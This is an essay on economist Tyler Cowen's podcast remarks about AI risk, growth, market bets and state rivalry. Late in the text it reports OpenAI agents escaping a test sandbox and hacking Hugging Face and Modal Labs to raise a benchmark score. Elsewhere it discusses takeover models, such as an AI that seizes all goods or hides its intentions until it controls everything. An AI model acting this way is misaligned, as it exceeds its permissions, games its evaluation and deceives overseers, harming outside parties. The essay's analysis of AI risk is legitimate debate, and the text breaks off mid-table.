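# Tyler Cowen as a podcast guest on AI risk and progress

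## The conversations, and what Cowen thought before 2023

Tyler Cowen is an American economist who holds a chair at George Mason University in Virginia and is faculty director of the Mercatus Center, a research institute there. He writes the economics blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok and hosts an interview podcast, Conversations with Tyler. He is also a frequent podcast guest, and since 2023 hosts have often asked him whether artificial intelligence could destroy humanity and how fast it will change the economy.

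Three of his books bear on those questions. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), he argued that growth in the United States had slowed because the country had used up its easiest gains. *Average Is Over* (2013) dealt with intelligent machines and the people who would prosper by working with them. The notes to his Call Me Back episode, *Optimism, AI (and the end of homework!)*, describe the book as "somewhat prescient" about AI. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), a work of moral philosophy, he argued that economic growth is the main thing a society should pursue.

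An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, for example through a collapse that leaves survivors but no way back to a modern economy. Cowen has mostly had that kind of collapse in mind. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Some researchers fear that such a system would pursue aims its makers never intended and that nobody could then stop it. Work on preventing this is called alignment.

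OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of stronger models for six months. Economists had little ready to say about the fears behind the letter. They study recessions, floods and wars, after which output usually recovers. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) still described the permanent end of humanity as a topic economists had "largely neglected". Cowen was an exception, having worked on a book about the long-term future for about twenty years and used GPT-4 before its release.

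### The guest appearances

The first conversation in the table below is ChinaTalk's *Tyler Cowen on AI and China* (2023), which Jordan Schneider released on 9 January 2023, two months before GPT-4. Cowen went on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, in May 2023 and again in February 2026. Between those two episodes, he made his third and fourth appearances on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where Dwarkesh Patel interviews researchers and economists at length. Two other hosts started from the great stagnation and asked whether it was ending, in episodes from the investment firm William Blair (2023) and the Niskanen Center (*Reviving capitalist dynamism, with Tyler Cowen*, 2024).

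The later appearances took place within about a year. Bloomberg released Odd Lots' *Tyler Cowen on Why AI Hasn't Changed the World Yet* (2025) on 20 November 2025. Microsoft released *Economist Tyler Cowen on the positive side of AI negativity* (2026), an episode of its WorkLab podcast, on 7 January 2026. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and his former deputy Jon Finer hosted The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul (with Tyler Cowen)* (2026). The AI company Sana gives no date for its Strange Loop episode, *Tyler Cowen*, but Cowen mentions in it that he is 64 and expects GPT-5.6 soon, which puts the recording in 2026.

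| Date | Show and host | Main AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2023 | ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider | AI will not supply original big-picture thinking for some while, so classic texts gain value |
| May 2023 | EconTalk, Russ Roberts | People who predict extinction owe a formal model and a market bet |
| Early 2024 | Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel | Rivalry between states rules out a halt |
| January 2025 | Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel | AI will not bring explosive economic growth |
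| 20 November 2025 | Odd Lots, Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway | Established organizations add AI to old routines, which delays its effects |
| 7 January 2026 | Microsoft's WorkLab, Molly Wood | Unhappiness about AI can be a sign of real change |
| February 2026 | EconTalk, Russ Roberts | Slow institutions and the quality of government are the main concerns |
| 19 February 2026 | The Long Game, Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer | The smartest AIs are Western in outlook, a victory for Western soft power |
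| 2026, before GPT-5.6 | Sana's Strange Loop, Joel Hellermark | AI adds about half a percentage point to yearly growth |

Cowen distinguishes two kinds of AI pessimism. In *My Microsoft podcast on AI*, the blog post announcing the WorkLab episode, Cowen (2026) wrote that the pessimism of 2023 was "looking worse and worse". He meant the critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", machines that only recombine the text they have seen, and he expressly excluded people who fear the end of the world.

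The Australian interviewer Joe Walker had Cowen on The Jolly Swagman Podcast twice, both times before GPT-4. The first conversation was episode 104, dated 4 November 2020. The second, *Talent Is That Which Is Scarce*, was Walker's last interview of 2022 and is mostly about spotting able people. It touches on progress through Walker's opening premise that in the long run the allocation of talent "is almost everything". Walker's later episodes on AGI had other guests, including Larry Summers in 2024 and Francis Fukuyama in 2025.

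### Growth and safety

On 21 September 2018, a few weeks before *Stubborn Attachments* came out, Cowen explained his starting point at length in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. Cowen was the guest, but he released the interview on his own podcast feed, Conversations with Tyler, as *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*.

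Cowen's argument begins with the discount rate, the percentage by which economists mark down a benefit for each year it lies in the future. Discounting is sensible for a company's cash flow but gives absurd results when applied to human well-being over centuries. At 5 percent a year, one dollar today counts as much as about 39 billion dollars 500 years from now. Cowen therefore wants a rate of zero for well-being. Because growth compounds, once the distant future counts in full, a policy that slightly changes the growth rate matters more than almost any other. He concludes that we should maximize the rate of *sustainable* growth without violating basic human rights.

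Wiblin accepted most of this but asked why, if the future is worth so much, people should work on speeding up growth rather than on preventing a total collapse. Cowen answered that the word "sustainable" already covers that risk, and that growth and safety go together in most cases. A country that stays poor, he argued, gets conquered or cannot afford to deflect an asteroid. Wiblin thought this showed only that a society needs enough growth to stay stable, not that 8 percent growth is safer than 4. Cowen did not really refute that, but replied that the United States was growing at 2.7 percent, far too slowly for the question to arise.

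Cowen did not dismiss existential risk. He told Wiblin that earlier drafts of the book had "much, much more" on it, and that he cut the material because other authors, Richard Posner among the first, had already covered the subject. In 2022, in his second episode with Patel, subtitled *Talent, Collapse, & Pessimism of Sex*, he said existential risk "matters much more than almost anyone thinks". He disagreed with effective altruists, including Wiblin, about what anyone can do about it. Apart from a programme against asteroids, he saw few measures that differed from a familiar list, starting with economic growth and support for science. He said that worrying about the long-term future does not settle whether to be tougher or softer over Ukraine.

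So the disagreement is more about tools than about the size of the danger, and a specific measure shown to lower a specific risk would count against Cowen's position. He partly conceded this for nuclear weapons in 2018, when he said he wanted better warning systems and safer second-strike forces, and offered to fund any good ideas people had.

### The 800-year figure

Cowen worries about survival because the small yearly chance of a major war adds up over time. In 2018 he put the yearly risk of nuclear war below 1 percent, and the chance that two countries would exchange a nuclear weapon within 30 years at "easily" 5 percent. Over a thousand years he saw at least a 10 percent chance of a fall into violent poverty, "a kind of Mad Max scenario". He thought the yearly risk of extinction was not yet rising but would rise over the coming century, as weapons became cheaper and easier to carry.

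Patel has attributed to Cowen the estimate that civilization has about 800 years left. It comes up in their first conversation, Patel's 2020 episode *Tyler Cowen*, subtitled *The Great Reset*. The estimate came from a talk Cowen had given at Stanford about time horizons, which by then he could barely remember. He believed he had estimated "off the top of my head", half joking and half serious, that humanity had another 700 or 800 years, and he remembered this only because he had seen somebody repeat it on Twitter. The cause he gave Patel was weapons of mass destruction, not AI.

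The figure is also hard to reconcile with what he told Wiblin. If the yearly chance of collapse is constant and adds up to 10 percent over a thousand years, it is about 1 in 9,500, and the average wait is about 9,500 years, or roughly twelve times the Stanford estimate. Cowen did say "at least" 10 percent, which allows for a shorter wait, but the 800 years is only a guess at an order of magnitude.

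Cowen's philosophy depends a good deal on how long civilization will last, even though his estimate is rough. When he reconstructed the Stanford talk for Patel, he said the case for growth needs a future that is neither too short nor too long. If millions of years were at stake, people would care only about safety and hardly at all about growth. (He doubts that humans will settle other planets in large numbers, which is one reason he does not expect such a span.) If very little time were left, growth would not have time to compound. He had already accepted this second limit with Wiblin, saying that if civilization is likely to end quite soon, the right choice is "not about growth maximization". Someone who expects AI to end civilization within a few decades therefore has no reason, on Cowen's own terms, to put growth first, and the dispute is over whether that expectation is reasonable.

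In 2022 Patel objected that a nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone. Cowen agreed but said it made little difference, because he expected the survivors to live at medieval standards under feudal rule, probably for good. Patel pointed out that humanity had escaped feudalism once before. Cowen answered that people had lived for hundreds of thousands of years with almost no progress, and that only a few of the many semi-independent societies that existed around 1500 made much progress. Nobody has a good theory of why, so nobody should count on it happening again. This is a fair argument for uncertainty, but it doesn't support "permanently". When Patel called the view pessimistic, Cowen retreated to "I wouldn't say never".

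### AI before GPT-4

Wiblin and Cowen spent much of the 2018 interview on how humanity might end. They discussed nuclear war, climate change, destructive technology cheap enough for small groups, and a surveillance state that nobody could overthrow. Neither mentioned an AI that escapes human control, although Cowen called himself a big fan of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) had made that fear widely known.

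Cowen thinks economic growth arrives in spurts, each driven by a general-purpose technology, an invention such as the fossil-fuel engine that changes many industries at once. In 2018 he said the next spurt might come from the internet and AI, which were "not quite here yet", and he expected "a big period of explosive growth" followed by another slowdown. By 2026, in a conversation with Sana's Joel Hellermark, he estimated that AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth. He may have used "explosive" loosely in 2018, but he would not choose that word now.

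He was more worried about AI in the hands of governments. He told Wiblin that surveillance with facial and gait recognition was among the two or three biggest issues in the world. He feared that it corrupts rulers and raises the rewards of holding power, making a state less stable at the top even when its streets look calm.

Cowen's best-known phrase from the interview, that AI was heading towards "very powerful cash registers", came from a discussion of whether conscious machines might one day travel to the stars. He granted that a self-aware computer must be possible, since people are computers of a kind, but he suspected that biological material has properties silicon lacks. The remark is weak evidence of how he rated the risk from AI, because a machine can be dangerous without being conscious.

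He addressed that risk directly in 2022. Patel asked about effective altruists, and Cowen complained that they held very particular hypotheses about AGI with too little modesty. He said their power to reduce the danger, "however great or small, might basically be zero". He reasoned that a dangerous technology does its harm where procedures are worst, as with laboratories that handle pandemic germs, and that the sloppiest people do not attend classes on alignment. Patel replied that leading companies such as OpenAI seemed to care more about alignment than others did. Cowen said that would not help, because if AGI really is deadly, which he did not believe, careless successors will build it ten years later.

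Cowen did not consider that careful companies might use ten years, a long time in a young field, to find methods cheap enough for careless ones to copy. Well before anyone asked him about AGI, he had concluded that nobody could stop other technologies either. In 2018 he doubted that governments could regulate genetic engineering, because parents would go abroad or to a black market and standards would sink to the lowest common denominator. He rejected world government as a remedy for war because the European Union could barely hold together. He thought that even if only a return to a quiet, low-technology "hobbit society" could save the world, the attempt would require brutal totalitarians and might bring nuclear war closer. "We can't just slam the brakes on the car," he said. He later applied this view to AI.

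In 2020 Cowen told Patel that America's great stagnation was mostly in education, health care, other services and government, while the big technology companies were highly innovative. He later named several of those sectors as the ones that hold AI back. He had been more optimistic with Wiblin, saying that institutions were "way out-racing technology", but he was referring to China and India, which had grown by managing existing technology better.

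GPT-4 changed Cowen's view of when the AI revolution would arrive more than it changed his theory. In a January 2023 ChinaTalk interview, he still expected people to turn back to Plato, Kant and Adam Smith for a kind of thinking that AI would not offer "for some while — maybe never" (Cowen, 2023, *My ChinaTalk podcast with Jordan Schneider*). Three years later, he described his first session with GPT-4 to Sana's Hellermark. Within two or three minutes, he had decided that the AI revolution he described in *Average Is Over* had arrived, perhaps five years earlier than he had expected. He thought of how computers had overtaken people at chess, a history he knew well, and began planning changes to his career that same day. He has since moved about two thirds of his working effort away from writing, much of it into talks and podcasts.

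## Cowen's demand for a model and a market bet

When Russ Roberts asked about extinction in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 15 May 2023, Cowen criticized how people who fear it argue, rather than trying to show that AI is safe. People who feared COVID or climate change could point to models, he said, and anyone could read the assumptions and compare the predictions with data, whether or not they liked the models. He said he had asked many well-informed acquaintances for a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world, and that after some 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done".

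Cowen was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, and others who share that view. They felt that nobody had listened to the concerns they had been writing up for two decades. Cowen replied that they had never joined "the discourse of science". They wrote very long online pieces that stacked up arguments and made readers anxious, which he called bad practice under virtually any theory of risk communication.

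He also had a political complaint. According to the episode description that Cowen reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, the "worriers", the show's term for people who think AI will destroy humanity, are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. The two complaints are connected because a government that halts AI training has to police laboratories and computers. The harm from that is certain, while the benefit depends on a probability that nobody has derived.

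The demand for a model would be too strict as a general rule. Cowen himself has no formal model of the collapse he fears, and he was ready to support better nuclear warning systems without one. The demand is more reasonable as a sliding scale, where people who ask for more coercive power should provide more evidence, though uncertainty about a risk doesn't make it small.

### "Model this!"

Cowen had made the same demand a few weeks earlier, in an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post titled *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans? Model this!* Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued in a paper that evolution would probably favor AIs over people, and he put the chance of doom above 80 percent. Cowen admitted that he too had written plenty of papers that relied on verbal arguments. But evolutionary biology and economics both have many models of selection, so he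 could not see why Hendrycks had not built one before reaching such an extreme conclusion.

He wanted the model to include two things. The first was human choice. People keep and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so at least for a while AIs will evolve to please us. Few employers look for ruthless assistants. The second was the contract between a principal and an agent, which economists use to study how to get good work from someone you can't watch constantly. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can charge a fixed fee and let the agent keep everything the work earns, which gives the agent a reason to work exactly as hard as is efficient. An agent who dislikes risk needs some guaranteed pay and will shirk more, but Cowen expected even that agent to do a fair amount of work, because people would stop investing in AIs that shirked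 altogether.

These are sensible things to ask for, and Cowen found little about either in the paper. Both have a weakness, which he partly acknowledged by adding "for a while" to each. A contract works only if the agent can't just take the money, and people worried about AI are talking about a time when it could. Selecting AIs for pleasing people also rewards those that only appear to please them. A model could include both possibilities, which was Cowen's point.

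He also asked how well validated a model should be before a prominent person announces a figure above 80 percent, and offered to talk Hendrycks down to 79. The joke is fair, because a verbal argument can make a danger plausible but can't establish whether its probability is 80 percent or 20.

### Replies to the demand for a model

Cowen's demand surprised some of the people worried about AI, because they thought they had models. Ajeya Cotra had estimated when AI might match human abilities, and others had modeled how automation could speed up growth. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had split the argument for catastrophe into six steps so that readers could assign a probability to each. Cowen's defenders answered that the growth models don't extend to a catastrophe and that a list of probabilities is closer to a survey than to a model. They said an economist would want to see the incentives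 of the laboratories, the AIs, the regulators and the thieves, and how they all respond to one another.

Other fields don't meet that standard. No equation gives the chance of a war over Taiwan, so governments rely on war games and expert judgment. Even for COVID, where the arithmetic of infection was simple, public behavior was much harder to model, and many predictions about it failed.

One critic imagined someone 10 million years ago warning that the descendants of chimpanzees may threaten the descendants of ground sloths. (Humans and chimpanzees actually share an ancestor, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The two animals live on different continents, and a ground sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight. There is no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate, so the forecaster can only tell speculative stories, such as one in which the apes invent weapons. Any skeptic who asks for a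 model tested against data will dismiss a warning that turns out to be right.

The analogy shows that a true forecast may be impossible to model in advance. It doesn't help identify which forecast is true, since the same forecaster could have told a hundred stories about other animals that never came true. It is a good answer to someone who treats the missing model as proof of safety, but it does little to support a figure like 80 percent.

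Other people worried about AI risk agreed that a model would be useful. Much of the case for extinction depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and the better version does the same. One of the worriers compared two feedback loops. In the computer game Factorio, miners dig up the materials for more miners, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, can also compile a better version of itself, but each round gains less and the process soon flattens out. Which pattern AI follows depends largely on how much capability each additional unit of effort adds. This person offered $300 for an explicit model of that relationship and suggested checking whether it also wrongly predicts that a self-improving AI would have wiped out humanity in 1982.

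A user of Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money, turned the challenge into a bet on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge by 15 October 2023 that somebody had developed "an actual mathematical model" of the risk. One respondent had built a simple simulation in which alignment first improves, then falls quickly once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. According to the respondent, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. The Manifold question was a poor test of whether a good model existed, because it depended entirely on what Cowen would say.

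### A model in which the AI can seize everything

In 2024, one of the people worried about AI risk wrote a model for skeptical economists. The author had at first thought this would be a waste of time, because a modeler has enough freedom to get any result and Cowen did not seem open to persuasion. The model starts from an exchange economy, which is standard in graduate economics textbooks.

Each consumer begins with a stock of goods, always prefers more to less, and trades at market prices. Prices adjust until the amount people want of each good equals the amount that exists. Nobody produces anything. The author then makes one consumer a superintelligent AI and gives it a choice before trading begins, written *k*. If *k* = 0, it trades like everyone else. If *k* = 1, it kills the others and takes their goods. Its budget is therefore

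(1 − *k*) × (value of its own goods) + *k* × (value of everybody's goods).

In the model, an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone always exists, and no other equilibrium leaves the AI better off. This is because an AI that owns everything can consume everything, and no trade can give it more. The author allowed for a tie if the AI already gets all it wants through trade, but the model's assumptions rule this out, because an AI that always prefers more is never satisfied while anyone else owns something.

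This invented example illustrates the mechanism. Suppose there are two goods. The AI owns 2 units of the first and 1 of the second, and humans own 1 of the first and 2 of the second. Each side's utility is the square root of the product of its two amounts, so for a given total, equal amounts are best.

- Without trade, the AI's utility is √(2 × 1), or about 1.41.
- With trade, the two goods have equal prices, each side ends up with 1.5 of each, and the AI's utility is 1.5.
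- With seizure, the AI has 3 of each and a utility of 3.

Seizure is clearly the better option. Now suppose it succeeds only with probability *q* and a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing. The expected utility of trying is then 3*q*, which exceeds 1.5 only if *q* is above 0.5. A risk-averse AI would need better odds. If its utility is the square root of the figures above, *q* has to exceed about 0.71.

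The result also depends on whether the AI needs humans to produce the goods. Suppose the same goods arrive every year, but only while their owners are alive to make them. An AI that kills the humans gets 3 in the first year and then has to live on its own output, worth 1.41 a year. An AI that trades gets 1.5 every year, and by year 19 its total is higher, so a patient AI would leave the humans alone. But if the AI can run their farms and factories itself, killing them gets it 3 every year, which is again more than it gets by trading.

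So the conclusion comes almost entirely from the model's assumptions that seizure is certain and uses no resources, and that the AI loses nothing when people are gone. The author admitted that adding a term for violent seizure felt "almost like cheating". Standard economic models leave out theft and murder, so their agents can only trade peacefully. The model shows that peaceful trade needs an explanation, such as police, rivals or mutual need, but it doesn't show that these restraints will fail.

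Many economists expect powerful AIs to keep one another in check, much as people do. The author replied that AIs that each wanted to kill us would find a way to cooperate and share the gains, especially if only a few companies build them. If someone's real objection is that AI will lack the means to kill us, the author saw that as progress, because the sensible next step would be safeguards to keep AI from gaining those means.

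One could also build an AI that is easily satisfied. The author liked this idea but feared that people would deploy less limited systems because they perform better. This repeats Hendrycks's argument about selection and contradicts Cowen's expectation that people will choose AIs that please them. The model can't show which view is right because it starts once the superintelligent AI exists. Cowen had asked for a model of how millions of human choices would lead to that point, and this one leaves them out.

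### "Is he short the market?"

Cowen's other test is whether people have bet money on their worries. In January 2024, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel raised Francis Fukuyama's worry about the "last man", Nietzsche's term for comfortable people who would no longer defend their civilization. "It's a lot of words," Cowen said. "I mean, is he short the market?" He meant whether Fukuyama had bet that prices would fall. Cowen had once asked him, and he hadn't. Cowen then offered a milder test that doesn't require a bet, asking where the problem would show up in asset prices as it got worse.

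Patel applied the same challenge to Cowen's own fear that a nuclear weapon might one day cost $50,000. Cowen had said earlier in the episode, "I don't bet on things." He answered Patel that the VIX, an index of how much turbulence investors expect in the stock market, would rise at some point, "probably not soon". Patel noted that the VIX was surprisingly low, and Cowen agreed.

Cowen is not quite being hypocritical, because the catastrophe he expects may be centuries away, and nobody should buy protection now against a war in 2500. But with this answer he concedes that a real danger can have no effect on today's prices if it is distant enough. The market test can therefore count only against people who expect disaster fairly soon, as many of the worriers do.

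In October 2024, Cowen put his demand for a market bet directly to effective altruists in the Marginal Revolution post *Effective Altruists and finance theory*. He listed ten replies he had heard, including "I don't know when the world is going to end!" and "If the world is ending soon, what do I need money for?", and left readers to work out what was wrong with them. He said he had never heard anyone promise to study finance and look for a feasible way to go short. He also treated market prices as a collective judgment on predictions of doom, and found that they didn't support those predictions.

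He recommends buying put options, which give the holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. An out-of-the-money put has a fixed price well below today's, so it is cheap and pays only after a large fall. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026), he suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keeping the rest of one's savings in ordinary investments. If the disaster never comes, the money spent on puts has served as an insurance premium.

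He was replying to the science journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously and sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Shorting the market would lose money in the first case and be useless in the second. Simple arithmetic supports Chivers on this point. If a share worth $100 has a 90 percent chance of tripling and a 10 percent chance of becoming worthless, its expected value is $270, so someone who believes in a 10 percent chance of extinction should still buy it. Share prices can therefore be high even when investors see a substantial risk of extinction.

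Cowen answers that many bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a stage of visible catastrophe when the owner of a put can collect. The value of the bet then depends on the chance of a crash that comes in time for the owner to collect, which may be much lower than the chance of doom. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a worrier sees a 20 percent chance of extinction within ten years, or roughly 2 percent a year, and that a put returns 50 times its price in a crash. If every path to extinction includes such a crash, AI risk alone returns the put's price on average. If only one path in four does, AI risk returns 25 cents on the dollar, and ordinary crashes have to make up the rest.

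Some worriers think there will be no such stage, because a capable AI would hide its intentions until it controlled everything. Cowen heard this from several people at a conference in Berkeley. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he replied that they were predicting the failure of their own ideas, because if prices never fall in advance, years of further events and argument will not have persuaded even a few more investors. He asked why, in that case, the worriers were already so sure. He repeated the point in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (August 2026), where he said such people claim an "oracle-like" status for themselves and deny it to nearly everyone else.

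This is a good question for anyone who is certain of a sudden end. It doesn't work as well against Chivers, because investors could come to believe in a 10 percent chance of extinction and still hold their shares for the sake of the other 90 percent. Investors could therefore be persuaded of the risk without the market falling, though Cowen assumes otherwise.

Timing is also a practical difficulty. Rob Wiblin, who had interviewed Cowen in 2018, was among those who objected that someone worried about AI doesn't know when trouble will come or which stocks to short. Cowen replied that a danger confined to a few unknown stocks is not systemic, and that nobody needs a ten-year option because one can keep buying shorter ones. He is correct, but buying them repeatedly can be expensive. One fund that holds medium-term contracts on the VIX lost about 90 percent of its value in roughly five years,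 and the jump at the start of COVID only returned it to its level from about three and a half years earlier. Someone who expects trouble in ten years could be paying for a long time, although Cowen's fixed yearly sum caps the loss.

### Buying AI stocks instead

The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answered Cowen in September from his own experience. People worried about AI safety had given him mostly bullish investment advice, and he had done well by buying Nvidia shares on it. He wrote that these people believe AI will become enormously more capable and that this carries a real chance of human extinction. In his account, the second belief drives their policy proposals, but the first matters most to an investor, so the opposite of their view is "it's all a bubble".

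Cowen had already said that such holdings don't count. Shares pay a normal return for their risk even if the owner's theory is wrong, so he calls them easy bets and thinks only people's short positions reveal what they believe. This is fair for ordinary shares, but Yglesias also knows prominent worriers who recommend out-of-the-money calls on index funds, options that pay only if the whole market rises sharply. If it doesn't, the buyer loses the entire stake, so a call is as demanding a bet as a put.

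Those calls test only the belief that AI will be powerful. The worriers have still placed few bets on the belief that Cowen disputes, which is that AI will be deadly. Yglesias conceded that it is "a little embarrassing" for them that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism about AI.

Buying puts would not settle it either, because people also buy them for reasons other than worry about AI risk. Kotlikoff (2026), in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*, reported on 1 November that the Nasdaq Composite had fallen 8 percent since its peak on 6 October, and warned of a much larger crash in AI stocks. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff*, investors were turning to puts to protect their gains as AI shares fell and borrowing costs rose. If AI disappoints and the market collapses, a worrier who took Cowen's advice will make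 money even though the worry was mistaken.

### Interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a market test that avoids some of these problems. (Halperin also commented on a draft of the seizure model.) The test uses real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years have little reason to save now. They would rather borrow and spend, so lenders can charge more. In the standard growth model, the real rate is roughly the sum of people's impatience, the yearly chance of extinction, and expected growth multiplied by a number for how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer. If everyone came to expect a 3 percent yearly chance of extinction, the rate would rise by about 3 percentage points.

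Long-term real interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that investors expected neither kind of transformation soon and that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of such AI within ten years. Either the markets were right or investors were missing at least $1 trillion in gains on US government bonds alone. Someone who fears that AI will end the world and thinks the markets are wrong can borrow cheaply now and spend the money beforehand, so the bet doesn't require collecting winnings afterward.

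This is a better test than Cowen's of whether investors expect transformative AI soon, because expecting either a boom or a catastrophe would raise interest rates, whereas the two can cancel out in share prices. For the same reason, high rates would not show whether investors expected a boom or feared extinction. Low rates are evidence against short timelines to either outcome.

It also depends on investors having a strong reason to correct a mistaken price. One critic assumed that an investor who correctly bets on AI arriving within ten years would gain 162 percent in total. That is about 10 percent a year, not much better than an ordinary stock fund had returned over the previous two decades. After allowing for losses if the bet failed, the critic put the return at 5 or 6 percent. Few investors would take that trade even if they believed the forecast, so the price could stay wrong for years.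 Chow and colleagues called their argument the best outside evidence on when AI will arrive, but "only one model among a mixture of models".

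## Cowen's case that rivalry between states rules out a halt

The dispute over models and markets matters less for policy if nobody could halt AI. In January 2024, in his third appearance on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cowen argued that nobody can. His argument doesn't seem to depend on how likely AI is to kill everyone.

1. The world is decentralized. It consists of rival states and firms, and no one can impose a decision on all the others.
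2. In such a world nobody can simply legislate safety, because rivals outside the law carry on.
3. The relative safety of the past came from fairly benevolent nations that became hegemons, states strong enough to set and enforce rules for others.
4. The United States, Britain and some other friendly nations should therefore establish dominance in AI.

Cowen told Patel that the choice of a decentralized world may have been made hundreds of millions or even billions of years ago. He seems to mean evolution, in which creatures compete and intelligence gives an advantage, so nobody can undo that choice now. He thinks people who worry about AI picture one big monster growing among little people, while he pictures many competitors who have to manage one another.

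He didn't explain to Patel how a hegemon produces safety, but he had given Schneider an example on ChinaTalk, in a conversation recorded in December 2022. If China invaded Taiwan and the United States did nothing, he expected South Korea and Japan to get nuclear weapons, and Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to want them too. Countries that trust a strong protector don't need their own bombs, which plausibly explains why so few have them. This reasoning applies only partly to AI, because a country that forgoes AI also gives up a technology useful in peacetime.

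Another part of the Dwarkesh episode weakens the argument. Cowen has long held that a society without a government would develop something like one, because its private protection agencies would have to cooperate, as banks do in a payments network that can expel a member. Patel asked whether this also applies to nations, which can jointly punish a country such as North Korea. Cowen called that a very good point. He said that anarchy is everywhere, even between parts of the US government, and that anarchies have "a fair degree of collusion if they survive". He wasn't sure how much collusion between states depends on a hegemon. But if rivals can collude when their survival requires it, decentralization makes a joint halt difficult but not impossible.

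Cowen doesn't fully trust the United States as a hegemon either. He told Patel he is a fairly patriotic American who knows his government's long history of killing and enslaving people. A hegemon would hold AI for a long time, so its conduct in its worst period may matter more than its average conduct. He said that power corrupts and that the US government could become worse because it leads in AI. He would still choose it over China or Russia. He expressed the same doubt on ChinaTalk, saying that AI might assure "yet another American century" and that this worried him.

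### The $50,000 nuclear weapon

Cowen's other argument against a halt is that AI will help with other dangers. Patel asked whether uncertainty about AI was itself a reason to worry. Cowen said it always is, but that people face many risks at once and more intelligence is more likely to reduce them than increase them. He would worry more about AI if it were the only risk.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world is without AI. Suppose AI halves the chance of a collapse from other causes over the next thousand years but carries a one-time risk of its own. If the chance without AI is 10 percent, the minimum Cowen gave in 2018, AI improves the odds only if its own risk is below about 5 percent. If the chance without AI is 80 percent, that limit rises to about 67 percent.

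By 2024 Cowen sounded closer to the gloomier case. He told Patel that the risk of everyone dying is "quite low", but that there is "quite a high risk" of humanity falling back, with a much smaller population, into a chaotic existence like that of the medieval Balkans. He said this was probably the default, with or without AI.

Cowen fears that energy could become so cheap that almost anyone can destroy things. He asked what the world would look like if destroying a city with a nuclear weapon cost $50,000, about the price of a new pickup truck. He said that world might be more stable than people think, but he could easily imagine it collapsing.

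Patel objected that intelligence is what would make the weapon so cheap, and that if centuries of cleverness lead to such a weapon, cleverness isn't always good. Cowen answered that humans are doing better than the other great apes, that he would take the gamble, and that it is too late to turn back. He later admitted that AI could speed the path to cheap energy. AI might therefore raise the other risks, so there is little reason to assume it would halve them. One critic of the episode remarked that the other great apes are a reason to hesitate before creating something more intelligent than ourselves.

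A halt would also only postpone AI. If the risk from other causes is 10 percent over a thousand years, waiting 20 years exposes humanity to about 0.2 percentage points of it. If the risk is 80 percent, the figure is about 3 points. A pause that lowered AI's own risk by more than this would be worth having for the sake of survival alone, though it would also slow growth. Cowen can reply that nobody can arrange a 20-year pause, but then the argument from other dangers adds little to the argument from rivalry.

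A hegemon doesn't help much against a bomb that costs $50,000. It can deter governments, which have territory and leaders to lose, but it would have to watch nearly everyone to stop private buyers, and Cowen told Wiblin in 2018 that surveillance corrupts rulers.

### Losing control of the AI itself

In February 2024, a blogger who worries about AI risk reviewed the episode point by point. The blogger praised much of what Cowen said about the near future, but argued that Cowen assumes, without saying so, that AI will remain a tool of roughly human ability. Cowen expected AIs to trade with one another, hold property and use their own currencies, but he didn't ask who would be in charge once people had handed much of the economy to AIs that compete for resources. He doubted that intelligence could rise far beyond a certain level. His claim that collapse is the default "with or without AI" holds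 only if AI changes rather little.

The reviewer also found it odd that Cowen expects AI to be strong enough to make a country dominant but too weak to sustain 10 percent growth. These expectations are not strictly inconsistent, since a modest advantage can win a war without transforming an economy. On the whole, though, the reviewer's criticism is fair. Cowen has an answer to who should control AI, which is the main question if AI is a tool. But if it may stop being a tool, people also need to know whether anyone can control it, and American leadership doesn't settle that. Leadership helps only if the leader uses some of its lead to make the system safe.

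An incident at OpenAI illustrates the difference. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. No foreign rival was involved, and the lead of American companies did not prevent it. OpenAI could still pause its training afterward, so the incident fell far short of the permanent loss of control that the worriers fear.

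The danger of losing control also changes the rivalry. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The table below gives invented scores for one of two rival states. The last column includes a 40 percent chance that AI escapes control, whoever builds it, and leaves both states with nothing.

| What the two states do | No risk of losing control | 40 percent risk |
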